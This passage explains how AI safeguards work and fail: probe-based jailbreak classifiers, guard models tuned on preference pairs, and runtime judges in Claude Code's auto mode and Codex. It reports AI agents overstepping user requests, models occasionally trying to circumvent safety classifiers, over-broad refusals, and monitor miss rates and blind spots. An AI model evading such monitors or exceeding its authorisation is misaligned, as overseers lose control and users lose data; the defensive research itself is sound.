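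w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_k / τ)

In this formula z_t is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so scoring the opening of a conversation as harmless adds little to the loss even if the conversation later turns harmful. A high-scoring token in a conversation that stays harmless dominates the loss. The averaging stops a single odd word from triggering a flag. In tests on recorded attacks, leaving out either the weighting or the averaging made the probe worse.

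The probe let through about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attacks when it used all of the chatbot's layers as input. That was almost as good as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Anthropic's post about the new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that a model's internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test it directly.

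In the final system, a probe scores every exchange. If the score crosses a threshold, a Haiku 4.5 classifier also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

| System | Cost relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
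| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

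One vulnerability is too little evidence to rank this system above the cascade. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that judging the question and answer together helps. That comparison is still imperfect, because the researchers raised the top reward and replaced half the questions before testing the last two systems.

The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. The system scored these conversations in a shadow deployment, so its verdicts did not affect users. Anthropic compares this figure with the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper and reports an 87% drop. This comparison makes the new system look better than it should, because the researchers' own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The 0.05% is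 also not strictly a false positive rate, since it counts every flagged exchange, including any that were flagged correctly.

### How the classifiers stand in late 2026

A classifier can have a very low refusal rate when its constitution covers a narrow subject. Anthropic accepted a higher rate in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5, which it believed could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The company initially blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, the day after the announcement, a journalist triggered the safeguards by asking the model "What is protein?"

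The system passed blocked biology questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them, and that model could answer most harmless questions well enough. This made false positives less of a problem for users, and it probably made the broad block easier to accept.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. The retrained classifier allowed questions about symptoms and laboratory results but still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic also blocks some questions that are very probably harmless,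 as a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

The next two releases kept this approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has more permissive classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same biological safeguards as for Fable and a temporarily wider margin in cybersecurity. Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

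Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November and reported about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. These percentages show that users were interrupted less often, but they don't give a false positive rate because they don't include the original number of blocks or how many were justified.

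The company has also added a slower check behind the classifiers. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it answers. Like a probe, this takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with that classifier, which also makes errors. The assessments only mark conversations for later review and don't block them, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. If they did block, a 1% false positive rate would interrupt far more harmless conversations than the classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*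 did.

### What carries over to agents

The same method of generating training data should work for tool calls. The online shop from the earlier example could list harmful categories, such as refunding an item the customer never mentioned, and harmless ones that resemble them, such as refunding one item from a large order. A model would then have to write whole trajectories with consistent emails, order records and payments, which is harder than writing a question and an answer. The harmless examples would matter at least as much as in chemistry, because most of the agent's calls are refunds that someone requested.

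Like the exchange classifier, a guard for agents needs to judge an action together with the request that led to it, since only the customer's request could show that the headphones refund was wrong. Probes can also work for agents, but only if developers run the model themselves, because a company that uses a model through an online service usually can't see its activations. Stopping an output midway matters less for agents, because a guard can hold a tool call until it is complete.

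The test results may not carry over to agents. Sharma, Cunningham and their colleagues measured only how the classifiers handle dangerous knowledge in text, and Sharma and colleagues leave open how well they would work outside a chatbot with preset questions. A list of forbidden subjects can cover instructions for making a nerve agent, which are dangerous whoever asks for them, but it can't show whether a user authorised a deletion or a payment.

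A single miss can also do more damage when the classifier guards an agent. Someone building a weapon needs dozens of good answers, so a classifier that blocks most of them may stop the project. But an agent can erase a database with one bad command. A 5% miss rate could therefore be disastrous for an agent even if it is acceptable against a weapon builder.

In the jailbreak tests, the attacker was always the user, so the results don't measure protection against prompt injection or overeager actions. A classifier for dangerous chemistry also has no category for an agent's own attempts to get past a safeguard. Anthropic found occasional attempts of this kind while monitoring its staff's use of Claude Opus 5. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model tried to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task.

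## Tuning a guard model on preference pairs

Anthropic trained its classifiers on separate examples, each with one correct label. Many other guard models are language models that write a verdict, often after some reasoning, and the same guard can write different verdicts for the same case. Developers can make such a guard more consistent by training it on preference pairs. Each pair contains two outputs for the same input, one marked as better, and for a guard these are usually a correct verdict and a wrong one. Developers also train agents on preference pairs, but here the pairs change only the guard.

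### Why a guard wavers on close cases

Suppose a customer of the online shop writes, "The kettle is broken and the headphones aren't much better. Please refund the $40." The kettle cost $40, but the agent proposes to refund both items. A guard might allow the headphones refund because the customer complained about both products. Or it might correctly block that refund because the customer asked for only $40. In ten runs, it might block the refund six times.

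Supervised training raises the probability of the correct output for each labelled example. This works well where similar examples share a label. Near the boundary between safe and unsafe, almost identical cases have opposite labels, so the guard can give both verdicts a substantial probability.

Written reasoning adds to the problem. If a guard answers with one word, making the right word more likely makes the wrong one less likely. But if it writes a paragraph first, supervised training mostly makes the paragraph in the training example more likely. The guard's own faulty arguments never appear in the training data, so they may remain nearly as likely as before. Even if a developer sets the guard to always choose its most probable output, a small change in the customer's wording may still change the verdict.

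*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) measured how often several guards changed their verdicts. The guards did so most often on the kind of case they judged least accurately. AgentDoG recognised only 26.5% of safe cases as safe, and its verdict flipped on 6.3% of safe cases but 0.4% of unsafe ones. TS-Guard, the guard model from *ToolSafe*, was less accurate on unsafe cases, and its verdict flipped on 8.6% of those but 0.7% of safe ones. Most of AgentDoG's errors were consistent, though, since it wrongly flagged over 70% of safe cases and flipped on far fewer. A developer can't correct consistent errors by training only on cases where the guard's verdict flips.

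### How DPO uses a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the guard to make the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, give the standard loss, which for one pair is:

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the case, y⁺ is the better output and y⁻ is the worse one. The guard being trained gives each output a probability p, and a frozen copy from before DPO gives it p_ref. Each log ratio measures how much more or less likely the output has become since DPO began. As before, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how strongly a given change affects the loss.

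In the shop example, y⁺ is the reasoning that ends in blocking the headphones refund, and y⁻ is the reasoning that ends in allowing it. When DPO begins, the guard and its frozen copy are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693.

Suppose that, after some training, the log ratio is +2 for the correct output and −1 for the wrong one. The correct output is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the wrong one about 0.37 times as likely. With β = 0.1:

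- β × [2 − (−1)] = 0.3
- σ(0.3) = 0.574
- L = −log 0.574 = 0.554

The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554. It keeps falling as the gap widens, but more and more slowly, so pairs that the guard already separates well have less effect on its weights. A smaller β lets the guard move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios. Ratios of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.554, even though the correct output would have become less likely. Supervised training on correct outputs counteracts this drop in likelihood. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds the supervised loss, with a weight of 2, to the DPO loss to reduce the risk of the model collapsing during DPO.

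### Finding cases where the guard disagrees with itself

GuardReasoner is a family of three guard models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama models. They judge whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

The researchers started with four existing datasets of labelled prompts and answers. They gave GPT-4o each case with its correct labels and had it write the reasoning that leads to them. This produced about 127,000 samples with 460,000 reasoning steps. Supervised training on these samples taught the models to write their reasoning and then a verdict.

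Next, the researchers had the trained model judge each training case several times, with settings that made its outputs vary. They kept the cases that produced both right and wrong verdicts, and randomly picked one right and one wrong output from each to form a pair. To find more such cases, they trained three more models on different parts of the data and added the cases on which those models gave inconsistent verdicts. This produced about 15,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

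Cases with more wrong verdicts count for more. The researchers multiply the loss for each pair by this weight:

α = 1 + Norm(k_wrong − k_right, γ)

The terms k_wrong and k_right are the numbers of wrong and right verdicts, and Norm scales their difference to lie between −γ and γ. The researchers set γ to 0.2, so the weight runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the hardest cases count at most 1.5 times as much as the easiest. Their ablations remove other parts of the method to see what each contributes, but don't remove these weights.

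Training for DT-Guard, a 4-billion-parameter guard from Ant Group, also uses the model's own sampled verdicts, but handles consistent errors separately. After supervised training, the guard judges each training case three times. If all three verdicts are right, the case needs no more work. If all three are wrong, there is no correct output to prefer, so the case goes into another round of supervised training with written reasoning. If the verdicts are mixed, the right and wrong outputs become DPO pairs.

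In *GuardTrace-VL*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) take their first preference pairs from disagreements between other models. Their guard reads images and text and checks a model's reasoning as well as its answer. For instance, the reasoning may explain how to break into a locked electrical box even if the final answer only recommends calling a professional.

Three vision-language models labelled each training case as safe, potentially harmful or harmful, and wrote a short analysis. The researchers used 4,625 cases with unanimous labels for supervised training. In another 4,950 cases, two models agreed and the third differed. The researchers turned these into DPO pairs and marked the majority's output as better.

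The second DPO round used pairs from two sources. In 287 cases, the three models had given three different labels, so experts chose a correct output and a typical wrong one. The other 726 pairs came from cases where the guard disagreed with the label after the first round. Another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, judged whether the guard or the label was wrong. If the guard was wrong, its output became the worse half of a new pair. Experts labelled just over a quarter of the pairs in the second round and less than 5% of all the pairs.

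### How much DPO adds

All three guards improved after DPO, but supervised training had already produced most of the gain. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

| Guard | After supervised training | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion parameters | 81.0 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion | 81.9 | 82.6 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 83.3 | 84.0 | 0.7 |
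| DT-Guard, 4 billion | 86.4 | 87.8 | 1.4 |
| GuardTrace-VL, 3 billion, first round | 90.7 | 92.1 | 1.4 |
| GuardTrace-VL, 3 billion, both rounds | 90.7 | 93.1 | 2.4 |

The guards were evaluated on different tests, so their scores are not comparable. The ablations give a single score for each version, with no range across repeated training runs, so a gain of 0.7 points could be partly luck, although GuardReasoner improved at all three sizes. DPO takes little compute in any case. For the largest GuardReasoner model, it took 5.3 GPU-hours, after 25.2 for supervised training.

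Much of GuardReasoner's small gain came from adding cases from three other models. Pairs from cases where the guard's own answers were inconsistent added between 0.2 and 0.5 points, and cases from the other models added roughly another 0.5 at every model size. The gains were uneven. In the smallest model, refusal detection rose by 3.0 points while the detection of harmful prompts fell by 1.4.

The written reasoning seems to have helped more than DPO, but it is hard to say by how much. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same four datasets without reasoning scored 67.5, almost 16 points below the version with reasoning. But a model trained without reasoning on only one of those datasets scored 78.9, about 4 points below the version with reasoning.

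In the main comparison, the largest GuardReasoner model averaged 84.1 over 13 benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a model of the same size, scored 63.3, and GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored 78.6. The closest dedicated guard was WildGuard, at 82.0. The comparison favours GuardReasoner, partly because the four datasets it trained on also supplied some of the test sets. In addition, commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to judge between 25% and 46% of the cases, and the researchers counted each of these as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". The scores therefore partly measure whether a general model will do the task at all.

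In DT-Guard, part of DPO's gain made up for damage from the previous training stage. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts with alarming wording, DT-Guard scored 93.6 after the first round of supervised training, 86.7 after the extra training on consistent errors, and 92.9 after DPO. Developers who add supervised training on a guard's worst cases should check that the guard still handles harmless prompts correctly.

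GuardTrace-VL gained the most, but its DPO rounds also introduced new cases, including all 4,950 in the first round. DT-Guard and GuardReasoner drew their pairs from data they had already trained on. None of the three ablations compares DPO with an equal amount of extra supervised training on the same difficult cases, so some or all of the gains could come from the additional training rather than the preference pairs.

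### Reasoning during training but not in use

GuardReasoner writes about 260 tokens per check, compared with 17 for a similar model that gives only a verdict. For the largest model, the average time per check rose from 14 to 36 milliseconds on one H100 processor. These averages presumably come from processing many cases at once, so an agent would wait longer for a verdict on a single tool call.

DT-Guard avoids this delay by learning from written reasoning during training but generating none at runtime. It outputs only three labels: the intent (normal, risky or an attack), the category of harm, and the safety of the text (safe, unsafe or borderline).

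Turning off a guard's reasoning at run time works only if the guard was also trained to answer without it. When Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a guard with reasoning on every sample and then switched the reasoning off, its average F1 was 82.8. A version trained without any reasoning scored 85.6. The best mixture included reasoning for all borderline cases and half of the rest, and scored 86.0. They attribute the first guard's lower score to a mismatch in format, because it had learned to depend on text that it no longer wrote.

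The finished DT-Guard beat Qwen3Guard, which is twice its size and scored 85.8, but it is not clearly better than GuardReasoner, a guard that reasons at inference time. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, DT-Guard's published score is 69.7 and GuardReasoner's is 78.8. On OpenAI's moderation set, DT-Guard leads 79.0 to 72.0. The two papers may have used slightly different versions of these sets.

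### Judging single tool calls

GuardReasoner, DT-Guard and GuardTrace-VL all judge text or images, and the tests that produced the DPO results contain no tool calls. StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, judges each tool call before the call runs. Zheng and colleagues trained it with supervised learning and then reinforcement learning, without DPO.

Their training data comes from a generator called StepGen, which first creates a trajectory with one unsafe action at a known step. It then keeps everything before that step and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other, it recognises the risk and completes the task safely. In the shop example, all three versions would contain the same email and order records, but the agent would refund the headphones only in the unsafe one. StepGen also writes a separate harmless trajectory that uses the same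 tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a refund tool as dangerous in itself.

Each of these matched trajectories is a separate input with its own correct verdict, so they are not preference pairs. They still train the guard on cases near its decision boundary. Adding the harmless trajectories that use the same tools raised F1 from 69.2 to 75.2 on a test of harmful tool calls. Adding labels for individual steps raised average accuracy on complete trajectories from 80.4% to 83.8%.

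After supervised training on about 3,000 examples, StepGuard wrongly flagged 30.7% of safe cases and missed 8.9% of unsafe ones. The researchers then used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The guard writes several responses to the same case, and each response earns half a point for the right verdict and another half if it also names the right type of risk. Training compares each response with the rest of its group:

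A = (r − μ) / (σ_r + δ)

Here r is the response's reward, μ and σ_r are the group's mean and standard deviation, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two of four responses earn 1 and the other two earn 0, A is about +1 for the first two, which training makes more likely, and about −1 for the others, which it makes less likely. If all four earn the same reward, A is zero and the case has no effect. Like DPO on a guard's own outputs, GRPO learns only from cases where the responses differ in quality.

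Zheng and colleagues' version, Balance-GRPO, multiplies A by two weights. The first is larger for the class, safe or unsafe, with fewer examples in the batch. The second grows when the guard's accuracy on a class falls behind and shrinks as that accuracy improves.

| Training method | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 30.7% | 8.9% |
| Standard GRPO | 24.7% | 11.7% |
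| GRPO with more safe examples | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| GRPO with fixed weights favouring safe cases | 14.6% | 22.5% |
| Balance-GRPO | 21.6% | 13.6% |

Balance-GRPO reached 82.2% overall accuracy, only slightly higher than the 81.5% of standard GRPO. Its main effect was to reduce false alarms while slightly increasing misses.

This trade-off was worthwhile when StepGuard protected a working agent. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks rose from 85.3% with the standard guard to 90.7% with the balanced one. On AgentDyn, a similar benchmark, it rose from 60.0% to 66.7%. The attack success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points on each, to 1.2% and 9.3%. Averaged over both benchmarks, the guard cut successful attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard, while task completion fell by 2.8 points. A 21.6% false positive rate would normally make far more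 tasks fail, so the labelled tests probably contain many more difficult safe cases than the agent met.

Results were less favourable on AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful tasks. StepGuard reduced the harmfulness score from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also cut completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues found no guard that balanced the two well on this benchmark.

### Adding classifiers to a frozen model

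DPO and reinforcement learning both change the guard's weights, so a developer who wants to cover a new risk may have to retrain and retest the whole model. SingGuard-NSFA, an open-source guard for agents, avoids this. According to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, developers keep the language model frozen and train a small classification head for each type of risk. Each head turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score.

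The model reads a case once, and all the heads then score it in parallel. This takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per case, and the developers say the system stays within its time limit even with tens of thousands of heads. A second mode writes out the model's reasoning for audits and human review. The underlying model comes in four sizes, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and first goes through supervised training with written reasoning. Help Net Security mentions no DPO or reinforcement learning.

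The heads resemble Anthropic's linear probes and also work on other guards. When the developers added them to Llama Guard 3, F1 rose by 17.6 points on a multilingual set of user requests, but by less than 10 points on two other tests. The developers also report F1 above 94 for all four model sizes. These are all their own figures, and the news report doesn't include a comparison with a guard tuned on preference pairs.

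A head always gives the same text the same score, so it avoids the variation that comes from sampling a written verdict. Close cases still get scores near the cut-off. A head also can't recover a distinction that the frozen model doesn't represent. If the model's representation doesn't separate a refund the customer requested from one the agent added, a developer would have to train the model itself.

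### Whose preferences the pairs contain

Few of the preference pairs described here come from a person choosing between two answers, as they often do in safety training for chatbots. GuardReasoner and DT-Guard treat as preferred whichever output matches the existing label, and nobody checks the reasoning in it. If the shop's guard correctly blocks the headphones refund but for a bad reason, such as that headphones are expensive, DPO still makes that reasoning more likely.

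The labels come partly from other models. For DT-Guard, Liu, Miao and colleagues had the language model GLM-5.1 relabel data from public sources. Where its label differed from the original, they ran it three more times. If all three runs rejected the original label, an expert reviewed the case. The researchers adopted the new label if the expert agreed with it and otherwise dropped the case. The training data therefore excludes cases where an expert found GLM-5.1 consistently wrong, though these might have been especially useful.

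The instructions given to a labelling model also affect its accuracy. Xiang and colleagues compared one model's labels with those of experts on 150 samples. The model was right 90% of the time with detailed instructions, examples and a required analysis, but only 62% of the time with Llama Guard's default prompt.

Errors in the test labels can also distort the results. Liu, Gao and colleagues had three annotators review a sample of cases that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong. After they corrected the labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. The original labels clearly contained errors, but the new comparison is unfair to the other guards. The annotators reviewed only GuardReasoner's apparent errors and saw its explanations, so their corrections were much more likely to raise its score than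 the other guards' scores.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) examines how preference labels are made, though its labels are for training a chatbot, not a guard. A language model records facts about each prompt and answer, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions. Eight written rules turn these facts into a verdict on each answer, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which answer is better. Anyone can recompute a label from the records and see which fact or rule produced it.

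Lyu and Rahmani then compared these labels with the same language model's direct judgments of the answers. In 93 of 443 pairs (21%), the direct judgment reversed the preference. The result can therefore depend on the procedure even when the model and the answers stay the same, though this comparison doesn't show which label was right.

The recorded facts can be wrong. Six people checked the model's reading of 200 prompts, and the model matched their most common answer only 76% of the time on whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. In all 43 errors, the model labeled a prompt as asking for such instructions when most raters did not. It also produced no usable labels for eight prompts, all among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. A dataset that silently dropped such failures would lose examples of a particularly serious subject.

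The chatbot refused 40.5% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones when trained on the rule-based labels, compared with 45.6% when trained on the direct judgments. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts in both cases. Lyu and Rahmani tested only one set of rules and one chatbot, and used the rule-based method to select the pairs, so the result doesn't establish that written rules are generally better. The choice of labels might similarly affect a guard's false positive rate, but the audit didn't test that.

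Even good pairs may not change what a model does. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese chatbot safer with DPO. In one, each pair contained a refusal and the chatbot's own harmful answer to the same request. By the end of training, the chatbot ranked the refusal higher in nearly every pair, and the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula had reached 1.03. With a β of 0.1, this means the refusals had become roughly 30,000 times more likely relative to the harmful answers. The chatbot still refused none of the 16 new harmful requests it was given.

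Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO's training figures compare two given texts, while the chatbot's behaviour depends on what it writes by itself, starting with the first word. A refusal can become thousands of times more likely and still be very unlikely. Supervised training on refusals did work. After it, the chatbot's second generation refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests. This is consistent with DT-Guard's use of supervised training for cases where the model never produces a correct output. A guard that writes its reasoning before its verdict could have the same problem, so its developers should have it judge new cases from scratch after DPO, even if the training figures look good.

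## Having a second model judge each action against written rules

Preference training encodes a developer's idea of a correct verdict in the guard's weights. Developers can instead write the rules down and have a capable model apply them to each action the agent proposes. They can then change a rule by editing the text, without retraining the model.

### From critiques in training to verdicts at run time

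This approach derives from *Constitutional AI* (2022), a training method from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. A chatbot first answers a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then critiques its answer using a principle from a short constitution, noting, for instance, that the answer helps someone invade another person's privacy, and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developers train the chatbot on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices become preference data for further training. The method applies the constitution only during training, so it doesn't check the finished chatbot's answers while people use it.

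A runtime judge applies the critique step to a proposed tool call while the agent waits. It allows or blocks the call but doesn't rewrite it, so after a block the agent has to find another approach. A single mistake can also do more harm at run time, when it might let a deletion go ahead, than in training, where one poor critique among thousands of examples has little effect.

A runtime judge needs rules about permission as well as harm. A model can usually judge from the text alone whether an answer helps someone break into a wifi network, but whether an agent may delete a branch depends on whose branch it is and what the user asked for.

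### The rules in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and commands that the user has already allowed through a narrow rule. The second contains edits inside the project folder. Actions in these two tiers run without a model judging them. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, new subagents and changes to files outside the project folder, goes to the third tier, where a judge decides. The judge, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is a Claude model working from a long prompt. In March 2026 the model was Sonnet 4.6, and by November the default was Sonnet 5.

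Part of the prompt is the same for every user and explains how to assess an action. The judge must consider what a command does, regardless of how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the judge evaluates the script. It treats commands joined together as one action.

The rest of the prompt contains rules that users can change. As Anthropic described them in March, the default had more than twenty block rules in four groups:

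- destroying data or sending it out, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting something without good reason, for example by running code from an unfamiliar source or searching for usable passwords
- skipping review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or deleting a colleague's jobs

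A short list of exceptions covers actions that match a block rule but are harmless, such as installing a package that the project already lists as a requirement. A third part describes the trusted environment, which by default includes only the project's own repository. The judge therefore treats an upload to the company's cloud storage as a possible leak until someone adds that storage to the trusted environment. Users write these entries in ordinary sentences, and Anthropic advises them to describe their systems as they would to a new engineer.

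The configuration guide from October 2026 divides the block rules into hard and soft ones. The judge's decision then has this form:

block = (a hard rule applies) or (a soft rule applies, and no exception applies, and the user did not explicitly ask for this action)

The judge also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of developers' standing instructions for the agent. Many of these instructions concern security, and few would work as fixed rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in such files with Claude Code's built-in permission controls. An automatic count found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules, but when two people checked a sample of the matches, they confirmed only about 35%, so the true share is lower. The program tended to count a match whenever a rule named a command or file that a control could block, even if the control couldn't express the rest of the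 condition. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which no permission pattern inspects. Hong and colleagues found that code could enforce 74% of requirements in three benchmarks, but they could write any checks they wanted, and their agents had a fixed set of tools.

### What counts as the user's permission

Under auto mode's prompt, the user's request authorises what it states, and anything else the agent chooses to do is unauthorised by default until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it authorises nothing. A general instruction to clean up a repository doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites the history on the shared server, but "force-push this branch" does.

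By November the rules on consent had become more detailed. According to Anthropic, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block because it doesn't name a branch. An approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission.

Users can also forbid things in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the judge blocks deployments that the default rules would allow. The agent can't lift the restriction by deciding for itself that the review has happened. However, the restriction is stored only in the conversation, which the judge rereads at each check, so it can disappear when the software condenses earlier messages in a long session. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen, since the software applies such rules before consulting the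 judge.

### Why the judge doesn't read the agent's explanations

Auto mode removes the agent's own prose from the judge's input because that prose could lead the judge to a bad decision. For example, an overeager agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that the target definitely belonged to the agent.

Auto mode hides tool results from the judge to keep an attacker's text from reaching it. If a planted instruction gets the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the judge doesn't need to see the instruction, because sending passwords there breaks the rules whatever prompted it.

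Hiding tool results also leaves the judge without some facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. A similar problem arises when a command deletes a folder specified by a variable whose value appears only in a tool result. Auto mode now blocks such a deletion until the user names the folder or the agent writes the full path into the command.

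### Two stages and their error rates

The judge works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, it reads the same prompt with a different final instruction and reasons before deciding. Because only the final instruction differs, the model can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

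Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False positive rate, 10,000 real tool calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second cleared all but about 40, a difference users would notice immediately. But the second stage examines only the calls the first one flagged, so it can't catch anything the first one missed. It also cleared some actions that the first stage had correctly flagged, which raised the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

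The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force push or a deletion, but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to a force push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's prompt, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

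Claude Code's auto mode made many more errors in a test built around vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 prompts about running software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent should touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the job was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that overstepped the request.

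One cause was the second tier, edits inside the project folder, which the judge never reads and which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files directly and got the same result. The judge also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it did assess, and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous prompts. But it suggests that the miss rate in ordinary use depends heavily on how precisely people phrase their requests.

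### What Anthropic changed afterwards

By August 2026 Anthropic had added hard rules, such as a ban on sending code or secrets to outsiders, and organisations could add their own. It also wrote rules that separate secrets from merely confidential material and limit where the agent may read and share each.

Other changes gave the judge more facts, partly in response to attacks that Apollo Research had devised. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks the state of the repository itself and passes the result to the judge, which therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Auto mode is also meant to check whether code is going to a public or a private repository, since an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak for a public one. But according to the October guide, the judge treats a repository as private unless the name, the address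 or something in the conversation indicates otherwise. If the agent looks up the repository's status, the answer doesn't automatically reach the judge, because it is a tool result.

The list of blocked actions has grown to more than 40 entries. Some new entries cover ways an agent could weaken its own supervision, such as disabling a test that protects a login system or typing commands into Claude Code's own interface. Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. In March the judge blocked uploads straight to a project's main branch, but by October it allowed them by default.

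### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's reviewer is a second Codex agent that judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary and calls to tools that require approval. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 with a low reasoning setting. It reads a shortened transcript and the exact request, then returns a decision and a reason. It can also make read-only lookups, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Its written policy, which is public, tells it to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted places, hunting for credentials, weakening security broadly and causing serious, irreversible damage. A company can replace the part of the policy that describes its own circumstances, and its version takes precedence over an individual user's.

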